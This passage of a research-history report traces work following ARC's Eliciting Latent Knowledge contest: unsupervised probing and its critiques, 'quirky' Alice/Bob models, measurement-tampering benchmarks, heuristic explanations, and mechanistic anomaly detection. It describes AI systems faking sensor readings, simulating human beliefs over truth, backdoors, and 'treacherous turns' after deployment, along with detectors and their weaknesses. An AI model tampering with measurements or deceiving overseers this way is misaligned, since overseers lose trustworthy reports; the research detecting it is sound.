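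A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss gives no reason to expect truth in particular. Let $h(q)$ be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and take the probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss on each question is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0,$$

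which is the lowest possible. The feature could be whether the diamond is in the vault, whether a human would believe that it is, or whether the question has an even number of letters. They also proved that anyone can convert a given probe into one that makes arbitrary classifications, without changing its loss (under a slightly corrected version of the formula).

These proofs show that bad probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them, and a linear probe may be unable to express most of them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the simplest one, the task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods all dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better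 than guessing. The simpler methods had learned to sort the prompts by the added word. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting points, and many of them had also learned to sort by the added word, some with perfect accuracy.

Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt gave a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt gave no opinion on the final example, but in earlier examples Alice answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The simpler methods mostly remained accurate, but almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's answer for texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics.

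Alice is a rough stand-in for the human whose beliefs ARC's bad reporter would simulate. The experiment with her stated opinion is weaker evidence than it looks that a probe can pick up a simulated person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched. This possibility doesn't affect their conclusion that the probes were not finding knowledge.

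They also found that contrast-consistent search and a method that ignores consistency make similar predictions. Scott Emmons had noticed something similar in the original results, where taking the direction of greatest variation between the paired activations was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the method's effectiveness seems to come from using pairs of statements, with the loss contributing rather little.

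The remaining disagreement is about how many truth-like features a model contains. Collin Burns had argued that there would be only a few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Their experiments don't count these features. Even with a short list, people checking the candidates would still face the problem Sam Marks described in 2024 of how to tell "true" from "true according to smart humans".

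*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is a later attempt to improve the method by addressing the same weakness. The subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

### Alice and Bob

Farquhar and colleagues ended by asking for test cases for measuring progress on ELK. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provided some in the same month. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. Each answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes if it contains "Bob".

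Bob's mistakes follow rules. On addition problems, he adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts $23 + 45 = 78$ and rejects 68. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he answers according to whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". The experiments test whether a probe can still read the correct answer from the model's activations while the model gives Bob's answer.

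In the most demanding test, the experimenters trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. This imitates ARC's setup, where human labels cover only the simple scenes. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers served as the floor and scored 0.53. A probe trained on the truth, in Alice's contexts, served as the ceiling and scored 0.87. The best probe in the test scored 0.79, so it recovered about

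$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the same kind of probe recovered 89%.

| Probe | Training questions | Labels | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired statements | Alice's easy ones | Yes | 75% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy ones | Yes | 69% |
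| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy ones | Only to fix the direction | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All | Only to fix the direction | 15% |

The last row shows contrast-consistent search used as its inventors intended, on every question, including those that nobody can label. It did far worse there than on a small set of easy questions, so not needing labels gave it no advantage in these tests. It was also sensitive to how prompts were worded. On one model, mixing differently worded prompts reduced the share it recovered from 67% to nothing, while the share for logistic regression on paired statements fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favor, Mallen and colleagues found that it seldom learned to copy what the model was going to say.

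Probes trained with labels sometimes learned to copy the model's output, especially when they read its later layers. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well on its training distribution as at any other layer. This resembles a strategy in ARC's original report of penalizing a reporter for relying on late, "downstream" parts of the predictor. It also loosely resembles the contest entries that limited which activations a reporter could read. Mallen and colleagues justify the choice by their own measurements, though, and don't derive it from either.

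The results are encouraging for models that know the truth but have learned to say something else in certain contexts. They are much less informative about a human simulator. The probes learned from Alice's contexts, where the model tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth, and go wrong only on questions that people can't check, which is exactly what a human simulator does. They left that case to future work. The models had also presumably learned much of the relevant arithmetic and geography before fine-tuning taught them the new behavior, so they already had a representation of the right answer that the probe could find.

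### Sensors that disagree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, August 2023) studied cases where an AI system makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. One of its four datasets is based on ARC's vault. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description of the vault includes "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and rewrite the other two checks so that they always pass.

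The experimenters train a language model to predict the measurements, then must turn it into a detector. When all the checks pass, the detector should separate real positives, where the diamond is there, from fake positives, where it is gone. They have a trusted set of simple examples without tampering, and a larger untrusted set where they don't know which positives are fake. For the vault, the training data has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives.

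The most interesting technique uses the robber's failures. If a robber tampers with two checks and misses the third, the measurements disagree, which shows that something went wrong. The experimenters train a probe to tell these examples from trusted ones, where the measurements always agree, then apply it to untrusted examples in which every check passes. If the model's internal state resembles its state during the failed attempts, the robber may have succeeded in tampering with every check.

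| Dataset | Measurements | How well the model predicts that all pass | Result of the detection techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python program | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.93 | Four beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | 0.91 | Three beat the baselines but remain far from the ceiling |
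| Rewritten texts | Positive emotion, predictions, references to movies | 0.75 | Probing for failed tampering clearly beats the baselines |
| Correctness of a function | Test cases | 0.80 | None beats the best simple baseline |

The prediction scores use the same scale as for Alice and Bob, with 0.5 for guessing. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no technique came close to this ceiling on the Python programs, but in their discussion that some almost matched it. The result is therefore best taken only as a clear improvement on the baselines.

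The last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their techniques failed there because of a real weakness or because the data was unrealistic. In ARC's worst case, where tampering may leave no trace, the technique would have little evidence to use. They also didn't train an AI to evade the detectors, which a system rewarded for passing the checks might learn to do. They chose to study tampering partly because, they argue, it should be easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge is to elicit.

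The contest entries closest to Roger and colleagues' work added or hardened sensors to prevent tampering. Roger and colleagues instead accept that tampering will happen and use disagreement between sensors as evidence of it. They thank Paul Christiano for helping to create the probe for failed tampering and one other technique, and credit Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, with the intuitions behind a third.

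### Citations, authors and methods

The answers for the four papers are as follows:

| Experiment | ARC's 2021 report cited | Contest cited | Winner among the authors | Closest idea in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes | None found | None found | Consistency between answers, used there as a repair |
| Criticism of that method | Yes | None found | Vikrant Varma | None, since it proposes no new strategy |
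| Alice and Bob | Yes | One entry | None found | Limits on which activations a reporter reads, loosely |
| Measurement tampering | Yes | The results post | Nate Thomas, by name | Extra sensors, loosely |

Mallen and colleagues cite one contest entry, the bottleneck design by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, but they didn't build the bottleneck. The citation is in an appendix on what "truth" should mean, where they list some properties that a representation of truth ought to have. They cite the entry for the property of being useful, either for the model's own predictions or for some other task. Roger and colleagues include the contest results in their bibliography, but the influences they name are ARC's original report and its later work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

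Two of the four papers have a probable contest winner among their authors, so the line between winners and outsiders is not entirely clear. Varma, who helped write the bottleneck entry, and Rohin Shah, who advised on it, both worked on the criticism of contrast-consistent search. By this report's standard, Varma went on to work on the same question by another method, as Marks did. Nate Thomas, who worked on the tampering benchmark, shares his name with the winner who, with Beth Barnes, proposed a sequence of reporters. The benchmark does not develop that proposal.

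Two more of the winners' names appear in the bibliographies. Another entrant who proposed a sequence of reporters was named Oam Patel, and an Oam Patel is the second author of *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues list its method among those that train probes with labels. A Nicholas Schiefer co-wrote *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which is about detecting models that researchers have trained to misbehave in secret. If these are the contest's winners, they too moved from proposing training strategies to reading the activations of real models.

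Winners also influenced the experiments less formally. Barnes discussed the long-term significance of contrast-consistent search with its inventors. Marks gave feedback on both the tampering benchmark and the work with Alice and Bob. One of the probes in that work, the difference in means, is the kind he and Max Tegmark had recommended two months earlier. His contest entry on continuity, however, doesn't appear in any of the four papers.

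Contrast-consistent search became the kind of research line the contest might have produced. Its inventors published it in December 2022, critics tested it the following year, and other researchers were still trying to fix it in July 2024. If someone had submitted it to ARC, it would probably meet this report's test for sustained work. An unpublished entry may have proposed something similar, but ARC's summary describes no strategy that trains a reporter on consistency alone, without labels.

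## The center's move to heuristic explanations

Mark Xu's March 2022 reply under the Alignment Research Center's contest results is the closest thing to a public forecast of where ELK research would go. Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three. In its 2021 report, ARC had hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem is hard, and Xu thought it was on track to do so. He wrote that ARC would probably keep working on ELK until someone showed that its core intuitions were flawed or a long time had passed without tangible progress.

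When that year ended in December 2022, ARC had published neither a solution nor a proof that none exists. In November, though, it had released a paper and a post that committed it almost entirely to one approach, examining the reasons why a model's predictions are consistent. The 2021 report had already listed this approach as its top candidate. Paul Christiano described the shift in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and credited no contest entry with the idea. Xu's forecast seems to have come partly true, since ARC could now say fairly precisely what it was missing: a definition of "explanation".

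### Estimates that an argument can revise

People can often make a good guess about a mathematical question that they can't settle by proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace many such guesses to one rule. When people don't know how two events are related, they treat the events as independent and multiply their probabilities. If someone later finds a connection, they correct the result.

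Suppose that a vault's camera fails on a given night with probability 0.1 and its pressure plate fails with probability 0.2. The first estimate of the chance that both fail is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. An engineer then points out that they share a power supply, and argues that this gives the two failures a covariance of 0.03. (The covariance is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds the product.) The new estimate is

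$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(A, B) = 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.$$

Another engineer may notice a backup battery that prevents some of the shared failures, and the estimate will come down again.

Twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13, are the paper's main example. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$, so the rule predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs up to $N$, and infinitely many overall, which nobody has proved. Known corrections, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raise the estimate by about 30%. But the rule also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$ unless it is corrected for the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. It can therefore give a false statement a high probability, and its probabilities don't include the chance that a new argument will overturn them.

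Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that could apply this kind of reasoning to any well-defined quantity $X$. Their heuristic estimator takes $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and returns a best guess, $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. The estimator must always give an answer and must combine conflicting arguments, whereas a proof checker doesn't have to give a verdict until it receives a valid proof.

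Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change an estimate. Simply taking the midpoint between the proven bounds violates the sum property. If $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more, then $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ each get an estimate of 1/2, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the four is 1 and the rest are 0, so their sum is 1. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and posed the search for one as an open problem. They did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can sometimes make it worse.

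Eric Neyman continued the search in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) on estimators for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicted that its estimate of 0.02 was likely to be 0.01 too low, the estimate should have been 0.03.

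### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Christiano's post applies these ideas to the vault, assuming a set of training scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The predictor's output in these scenes is highly regular. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the cameras agree with one another, and the diamond stays where it is. Researchers look for an explanation $\pi$ of how the predictor's weights produce this regularity. For a predictor that simulates physics, $\pi$ might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Nobody expects to prove such an explanation for a large network, so ARC wanted a weaker standard than proof.

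If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but $\pi$ no longer explains it because the atoms did not stay in place. If the robber hacks the camera instead, $\pi$ fails because the camera is no longer recording light from the vault. The system should therefore flag any scene in which the diamond appears for a reason other than $\pi$. Christiano called this mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs look normal.

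A real explanation would contain many separate reasons. Some could be bad, since even careful training data may leave tampering a small probability. The post proposes a way to deal with this, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that four reasons account for the diamond's appearance in the training scenes:

| Reason | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 60.0% |
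| The lock stops a robber | 39.3% |
| A guard puts the diamond back | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.3% |

The designers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones make up less than 1% of the effect. They call a set of reasons plausibly good if it covers at least 99% of the effect. For each new scene, they check whether any plausibly good set fails to explain it. The untouched diamond and the lock together cover 99.3% but don't explain a hacked camera, so the system flags tampering. It passes a scene with an untouched diamond because every plausibly good set includes that reason.

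But it also flags the guard, because those two reasons don't explain the guard's action either. The designers can prevent this by lowering the limit from 1% to 0.35%, so that a plausibly good set must cover at least 99.65%. A set without the guard covers only 99.6%, which is too little, while a set without tampering still covers 99.7%. However, the designers then need a much tighter bound on how often tampering occurs. The Alignment Research Center considered such false alarms mild and manageable.

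A greater concern in the post was that the system might flag good plans that work in new ways. If no one tries to rob the vault in the training scenes, an AI that stops a robber keeps the diamond on camera for an unusual reason, and the system may treat this as being as suspicious as tampering. In a comment on Christiano's forum copy of the post, dated 25 November 2022, a reader argued that important cases typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

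The post's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a clever defense saves it, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. Tampering can also make both readings normal, but then a safe diamond is not their common cause. The system would therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and check whether that point accounts for the readings' covariance. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

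### What the new approach kept and dropped

ARC kept the vault example, the careful training scenes and the worst-case standard, but dropped the reporter, at least from the first stage of the plan. Contest entrants had to say how to train the reporter to answer questions honestly, and most of their proposals failed because a human simulator could score as well as a direct translator. No model learns from human answers at the first stage of the new plan, so there is no human simulator to rule out. People also don't need to understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can check whether it applies.

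But the new plan offers less, because an anomaly detector shows only whether one regularity has its usual cause, while a reporter could answer many questions about the vault. The main difficulty becomes finding the explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could do this. He was still optimistic about the approach, partly because every approach to ELK might fail in the known hard cases, where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels.

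He also thought anomaly detection was a better subject for experiments than ELK itself, because existing models provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. He suggested several tests. In one, based on the Game of Life, two sensors on a 100-by-100 grid fire 200 steps apart. In training, this always happens because a single glider travels from one sensor to the other. The detector must recognize cases in which two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. Another uses a language model that writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. The model may lack the right answer, or it may have the answer but treat the character as not knowing it.

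The approach also had uses beyond ELK. A model might predict honestly during training in order to survive, then give false answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Christiano hoped that a detector could distinguish the two behaviors by their causes, even if both used the same parts of the model. Filan (2023) introduced the research as a way to get warning of "potential treacherous turns", the usual term for this kind of betrayal, when he interviewed Xu in July 2023. By then, eight months after the post, the vault was no longer the main example used to explain the work's purpose.

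### Backdoors and rare outputs

In 2022, ARC's first test case for anomaly detection was detecting backdoors. An attacker trains a model to do its job on normal inputs and misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. The defender receives the model and an input, and must decide whether the model's output comes from the backdoor. This should be much easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. Christiano proposed a hard version in which the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

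ARC later studied a formal notion of backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In September 2024, Jacob Hilton and Xu published a post on backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only for strategic reasons. Backdoors make good test cases because researchers know which inputs are attacks. But like the planted secrets in Sam Marks's experiments, they don't show how well a method would work on something nobody planted.

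ARC's other line of work from this period concerns outputs so rare that testing is unlikely to find them. If a model does something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding an example. Someone who understood how the model works might be able to estimate the probability without seeing the event. ARC's experiments used small transformers with one to four layers. Hilton explained in his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* that white-box methods, which use the model's internals, did better than drawing random inputs.

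The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then made outperforming random sampling its main goal. *Competing with sampling* describes 2025 as ARC's fastest year of progress since at least 2022, and credits most of this to the new goal, which is more concrete than the old ones. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some estimate based on a model's structure is always at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computation.

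Michael Winer explains what counts as a heuristic estimate in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The main rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. His example assigns $+1$ to a number with an even count of prime factors and $-1$ to one with an odd count, and asks for the average over all numbers up to $2^{30}$. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 540 even counts and 460 odd. A sampling estimate is $80/1000 = 0.08$. A heuristic estimate presumes that the values average zero and are unrelated, so the 1,000 results are no evidence about the rest, and the estimate is $80/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000007.

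This caution matters if a model behaves well whenever people are likely to be looking, because its behavior in tests is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The drawback is that an estimate can be badly wrong if it rests on a false presumption. Winer answers that any such failure must have a structural reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

### Random networks and trained ones

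ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks of fully connected layers. They estimate the average output of a network with random weights over random inputs. The standard method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs many inputs through the network and averages the results.

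Wu and colleagues don't run any inputs. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, an approximate distribution of the activations. To describe it they use cumulants, of which the simplest are averages and covariances. If two activations $a$ and $b$ have averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, the average of their product is

$$\mu_a\,\mu_b + \mathrm{Cov}(a, b),$$

which is the calculation for the camera and the pressure plate again. Higher cumulants add finer corrections for relationships among three or more activations.

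A single unit shows why this can be efficient. The ReLU, a common kind of unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deep network the exact calculation soon becomes intractable, so the method keeps only the cumulants up to a chosen order, which introduces a small error.

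Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, their best method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their methods outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for estimates of rarer events.

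These are strong results, but a random network has no learned structure for an explanation to capture. In the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, Hilton describes ARC's work on small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Model's accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling; more or less full understanding |
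| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no adequate estimate |

ARC measures "full understanding" with what it calls surprise accounting. Researchers add the bits of surprise in an explanation to whatever surprise remains about the model's performance afterward. The total should be no more than the amount of optimization that went into selecting the model. For the smallest network, the total was 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for finding two further pairs almost exactly equal. ARC thought this plausibly matched the optimization in training.

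In the largest of the three networks, the researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. For instance, one unit tracks the highest number seen before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations build up. Hilton wrote that matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, so it is still very uncertain whether the method can scale to the systems that motivated it.

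Hilton also notes that "mechanistic estimate", the term ARC now prefers, means essentially the same as "heuristic explanation", so the work from 2022 to 2026 is one continuous line of research. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have announced another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Unlike ELK proposals, these algorithms can be scored by comparing their estimates with the right answers.

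### Anomaly detection outside ARC

Other groups tested mechanistic anomaly detection without waiting for a theory of explanation. One of them, EleutherAI, used the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes for "Bob". Its *MAD research update* describes telling the two behaviors apart without labels as a case of Christiano's problem. The detector learns what the model's activations look like in trusted examples and flags later examples whose activations differ substantially.

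*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of many kinds of detector on models of this type. The detectors separated normal from anomalous examples very well on some tasks, but not on all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but isn't ready for high-stakes use.

These experiments test the task Christiano set but not the method he hoped would solve it, because the detectors measure how unusual a model's activations are without using an explanation of its normal behavior. Their mixed results therefore neither support nor refute ARC's approach. The original Alice and Bob prompts also contain the name that triggers each behavior, so a detector might react to the unfamiliar name. In ARC's hardest cases, no surface feature would reveal the tampering.

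### Objections to the agenda

The most extensive public criticism came from David Matolcsi, a former member of the theoretical research team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2025, he published a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC announced the series on its own site. One post was about finding explanations and another was about mechanistic anomaly detection.

An explanation of a large model can't cover every detail, so a search for explanations needs a rule for deciding which facts to include and which to replace with a more general principle. It isn't obvious that any single scoring rule would make all these choices correctly. A defense posted with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* compares the problem to ordinary training. It argues that a language model has too few parameters to memorize that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet gradient descent somehow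 gets the model to replace such facts with a theory when it should, so a search for explanations might manage this too.

This is a reason to keep trying, but the analogy is loose. Researchers training a language model have a clear target, the next word in a text, and can measure how well the model predicts it. ARC has to choose the target for explanations itself, and its work on the 432-parameter network shows that good explanations are hard to find even when the target is precise.

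An outside reader raised a different objection in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which Hilton posted in October 2024. The reader liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative version of the program that would test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyze models, without aiming for a universal theory of interpretability. Someone on ARC's side replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

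Winer's post also accepts that obfuscation, ARC's counterexample to several contest entries, could defeat ARC's own methods. If a finished model were obfuscated well enough, nobody could recover its structure from the weights. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind.

Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he doesn't think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the subject is "mostly on the back burner". In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on using explanations to detect anomalies. Winer says he is giving his own view, not ARC's.

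### Jacob Hilton and the other winners

Hilton, whose contest strategy was to limit how much of the predictor a reporter can read, is the one winner who clearly went on to work on this agenda. By 2024 he was publishing regularly on ARC's research, including a June forum post on formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting, the September post on backdoors with Xu, and the October overview of ARC's research. He and Christiano are joint senior authors of the 2026 paper on random networks, and he is now ARC's vice president of research.

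None of this work develops his contest strategy, which was to penalize a reporter for the number of activations it reads. That strategy has little in common with estimating a network's average output, except that both use the network's internals. His work on explanations and anomalies addresses the same question as ELK by another method. The results on random networks address that question only if one accepts ARC's argument that such estimates will eventually help reveal what trained models are doing.

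No other winner's name turned up among the people credited on ARC's papers and posts about this agenda. The surnames Chen and Robinson appear in both groups, but with different first names. Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma, who had won with the bottleneck proposal, discussed Christiano's post with him in the comments, though this wasn't research on the agenda. ARC never published a list of all the entrants, so some of its later staff may have entered without winning.

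### ELK in ARC's account of itself

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the paper on independence in 2022, it described the problem as "currently central to our approach to Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK). In his post, Christiano presented anomaly detection as a way to solve ELK, and said ARC would probably stay interested in explanations even if that approach failed.

By 2026 the emphasis had changed. Winer's post describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower the estimate. Anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan. He doesn't mention ELK by name, but he raises the problem in a footnote, where he suggests that anomaly detection might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras. Christiano's home page describes ARC as developing "methods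 for white-box analysis of neural networks".

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the goal as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. He still believes that explanations could help define training objectives in terms of the causes behind what people observe. But he writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

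Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. This isn't directly comparable with Xu's estimate of one in three, which was for a worst-case solution to ELK and had no such deadline. Christiano also thinks that if the current approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

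## Whether entrants followed the center's change

Jacob Hilton is the only contest winner known to have later published research on heuristic explanations, which he did at ARC. There are at least three possible reasons the others didn't. They may have lost interest in ELK because ARC moved on, most of them may have already stopped by then, or those who still cared about the question may have preferred experiments on language models to ARC's new mathematics.

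ARC's change became public within a few days, so these accounts can be partly checked against dates. According to the LessWrong index, the paper on the presumption of independence appeared on the forum on 20 November 2022, and Christiano's post on anomaly detection appeared on 25 November.

### When entrants last wrote about their strategies

No entrant turned up who was working on their entry in the autumn of 2022 and stopped soon afterwards, which would be expected of some entrants if ARC's change had driven them away. Eight of the 33 known winners posted about ELK on the forum between the close of the contest and ARC's change, and the last of these posts was on 30 April.

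| Winner | Last ELK post before ARC's change | Develops the contest entry? | First later work found on what models know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Viteri | 17 February 2022 | Unclear | April 2024 |
| Derek Shiller | 21 February 2022 | Unclear | None |
| Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar | 14 March 2022 | Makes it public | December 2023 (Varma) |
| Abram Demski | 30 March 2022 | Unclear | None |
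| Sam Marks | 27 April 2022 | No | October 2023 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | 30 April 2022 | Yes | None |

No work on heuristic explanations turned up for any of the eight. Hilton, by contrast, did post about explanations on the forum, but he seems to have posted nothing about his entry. His earliest post on explanations found here dates from June 2024.

Cunningham's last post came 204 days before the independence paper reached the forum, so the public announcement can't be why these winners stopped posting. This supports the view that entrants had already stopped, but only for the winners who left a dated record, about a quarter of the total. The index doesn't credit any of the other 25 with an ELK post in those months, though it omits some authors and lists others under pseudonyms. It has even less information about the people whose 141 proposals won nothing.

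Winners may also have known about ARC's plans before the public did. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a grant to ARC for a research and networking event for contest winners. It gives the amount as $72,000 in one place, with a date of July 2022, and as $54,543 in another. Participants were to run most of the event, sharing what they were working on, and professional alignment researchers were to visit and present their work. If the event went ahead, winners could have heard there that ARC was turning to explanations.

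The grant is also some evidence that ARC did not leave entrants to themselves after March. Bergal and colleagues reasoned that the winners were unusually likely to be able to contribute to alignment, and that retreats have a strong record of getting people more involved. But a retreat could easily lead someone to drop a contest strategy by introducing them to researchers working on other things.

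### Posts about ELK by year

Readers can use the index to look beyond the named winners. A copy from June 2026 lists 109 posts, three of them from December 2021.

| Period | Posts | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2022 | 24 | 8.0 |
| April to October 2022 | 19 | 2.7 |
| November and December 2022 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 14 | 1.2 |
| January to mid-June 2026 | 5 | 0.9 |

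The rate of posting fell by two thirds in the spring of 2022, after the contest ended and before ARC changed direction. Judging by their titles, at least five of the 19 posts from April to October are introductions or summaries, so new ideas probably declined more steeply than posts did.

Posts on the subject picked up again at the end of the year, with different content. Of the ten posts from 20 November to the end of December, six were by or about ARC and four were about the paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues on probing without labels. Seven of the 20 posts from 2023 have titles that refer to that paper, its method or unsupervised knowledge discovery, and no title from that year mentions heuristic explanations or anomaly detection. Forum writers in general, then, seem to have focused on experiments on language models.

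The index is a rough measure because it lists only posts that someone has given the right tag. It omits Marks's 2024 post on classifiers, which uses ELK as a main example, and all three of Hilton's 2024 posts on ARC's research. It therefore undercounts posts in both directions an entrant might have taken.

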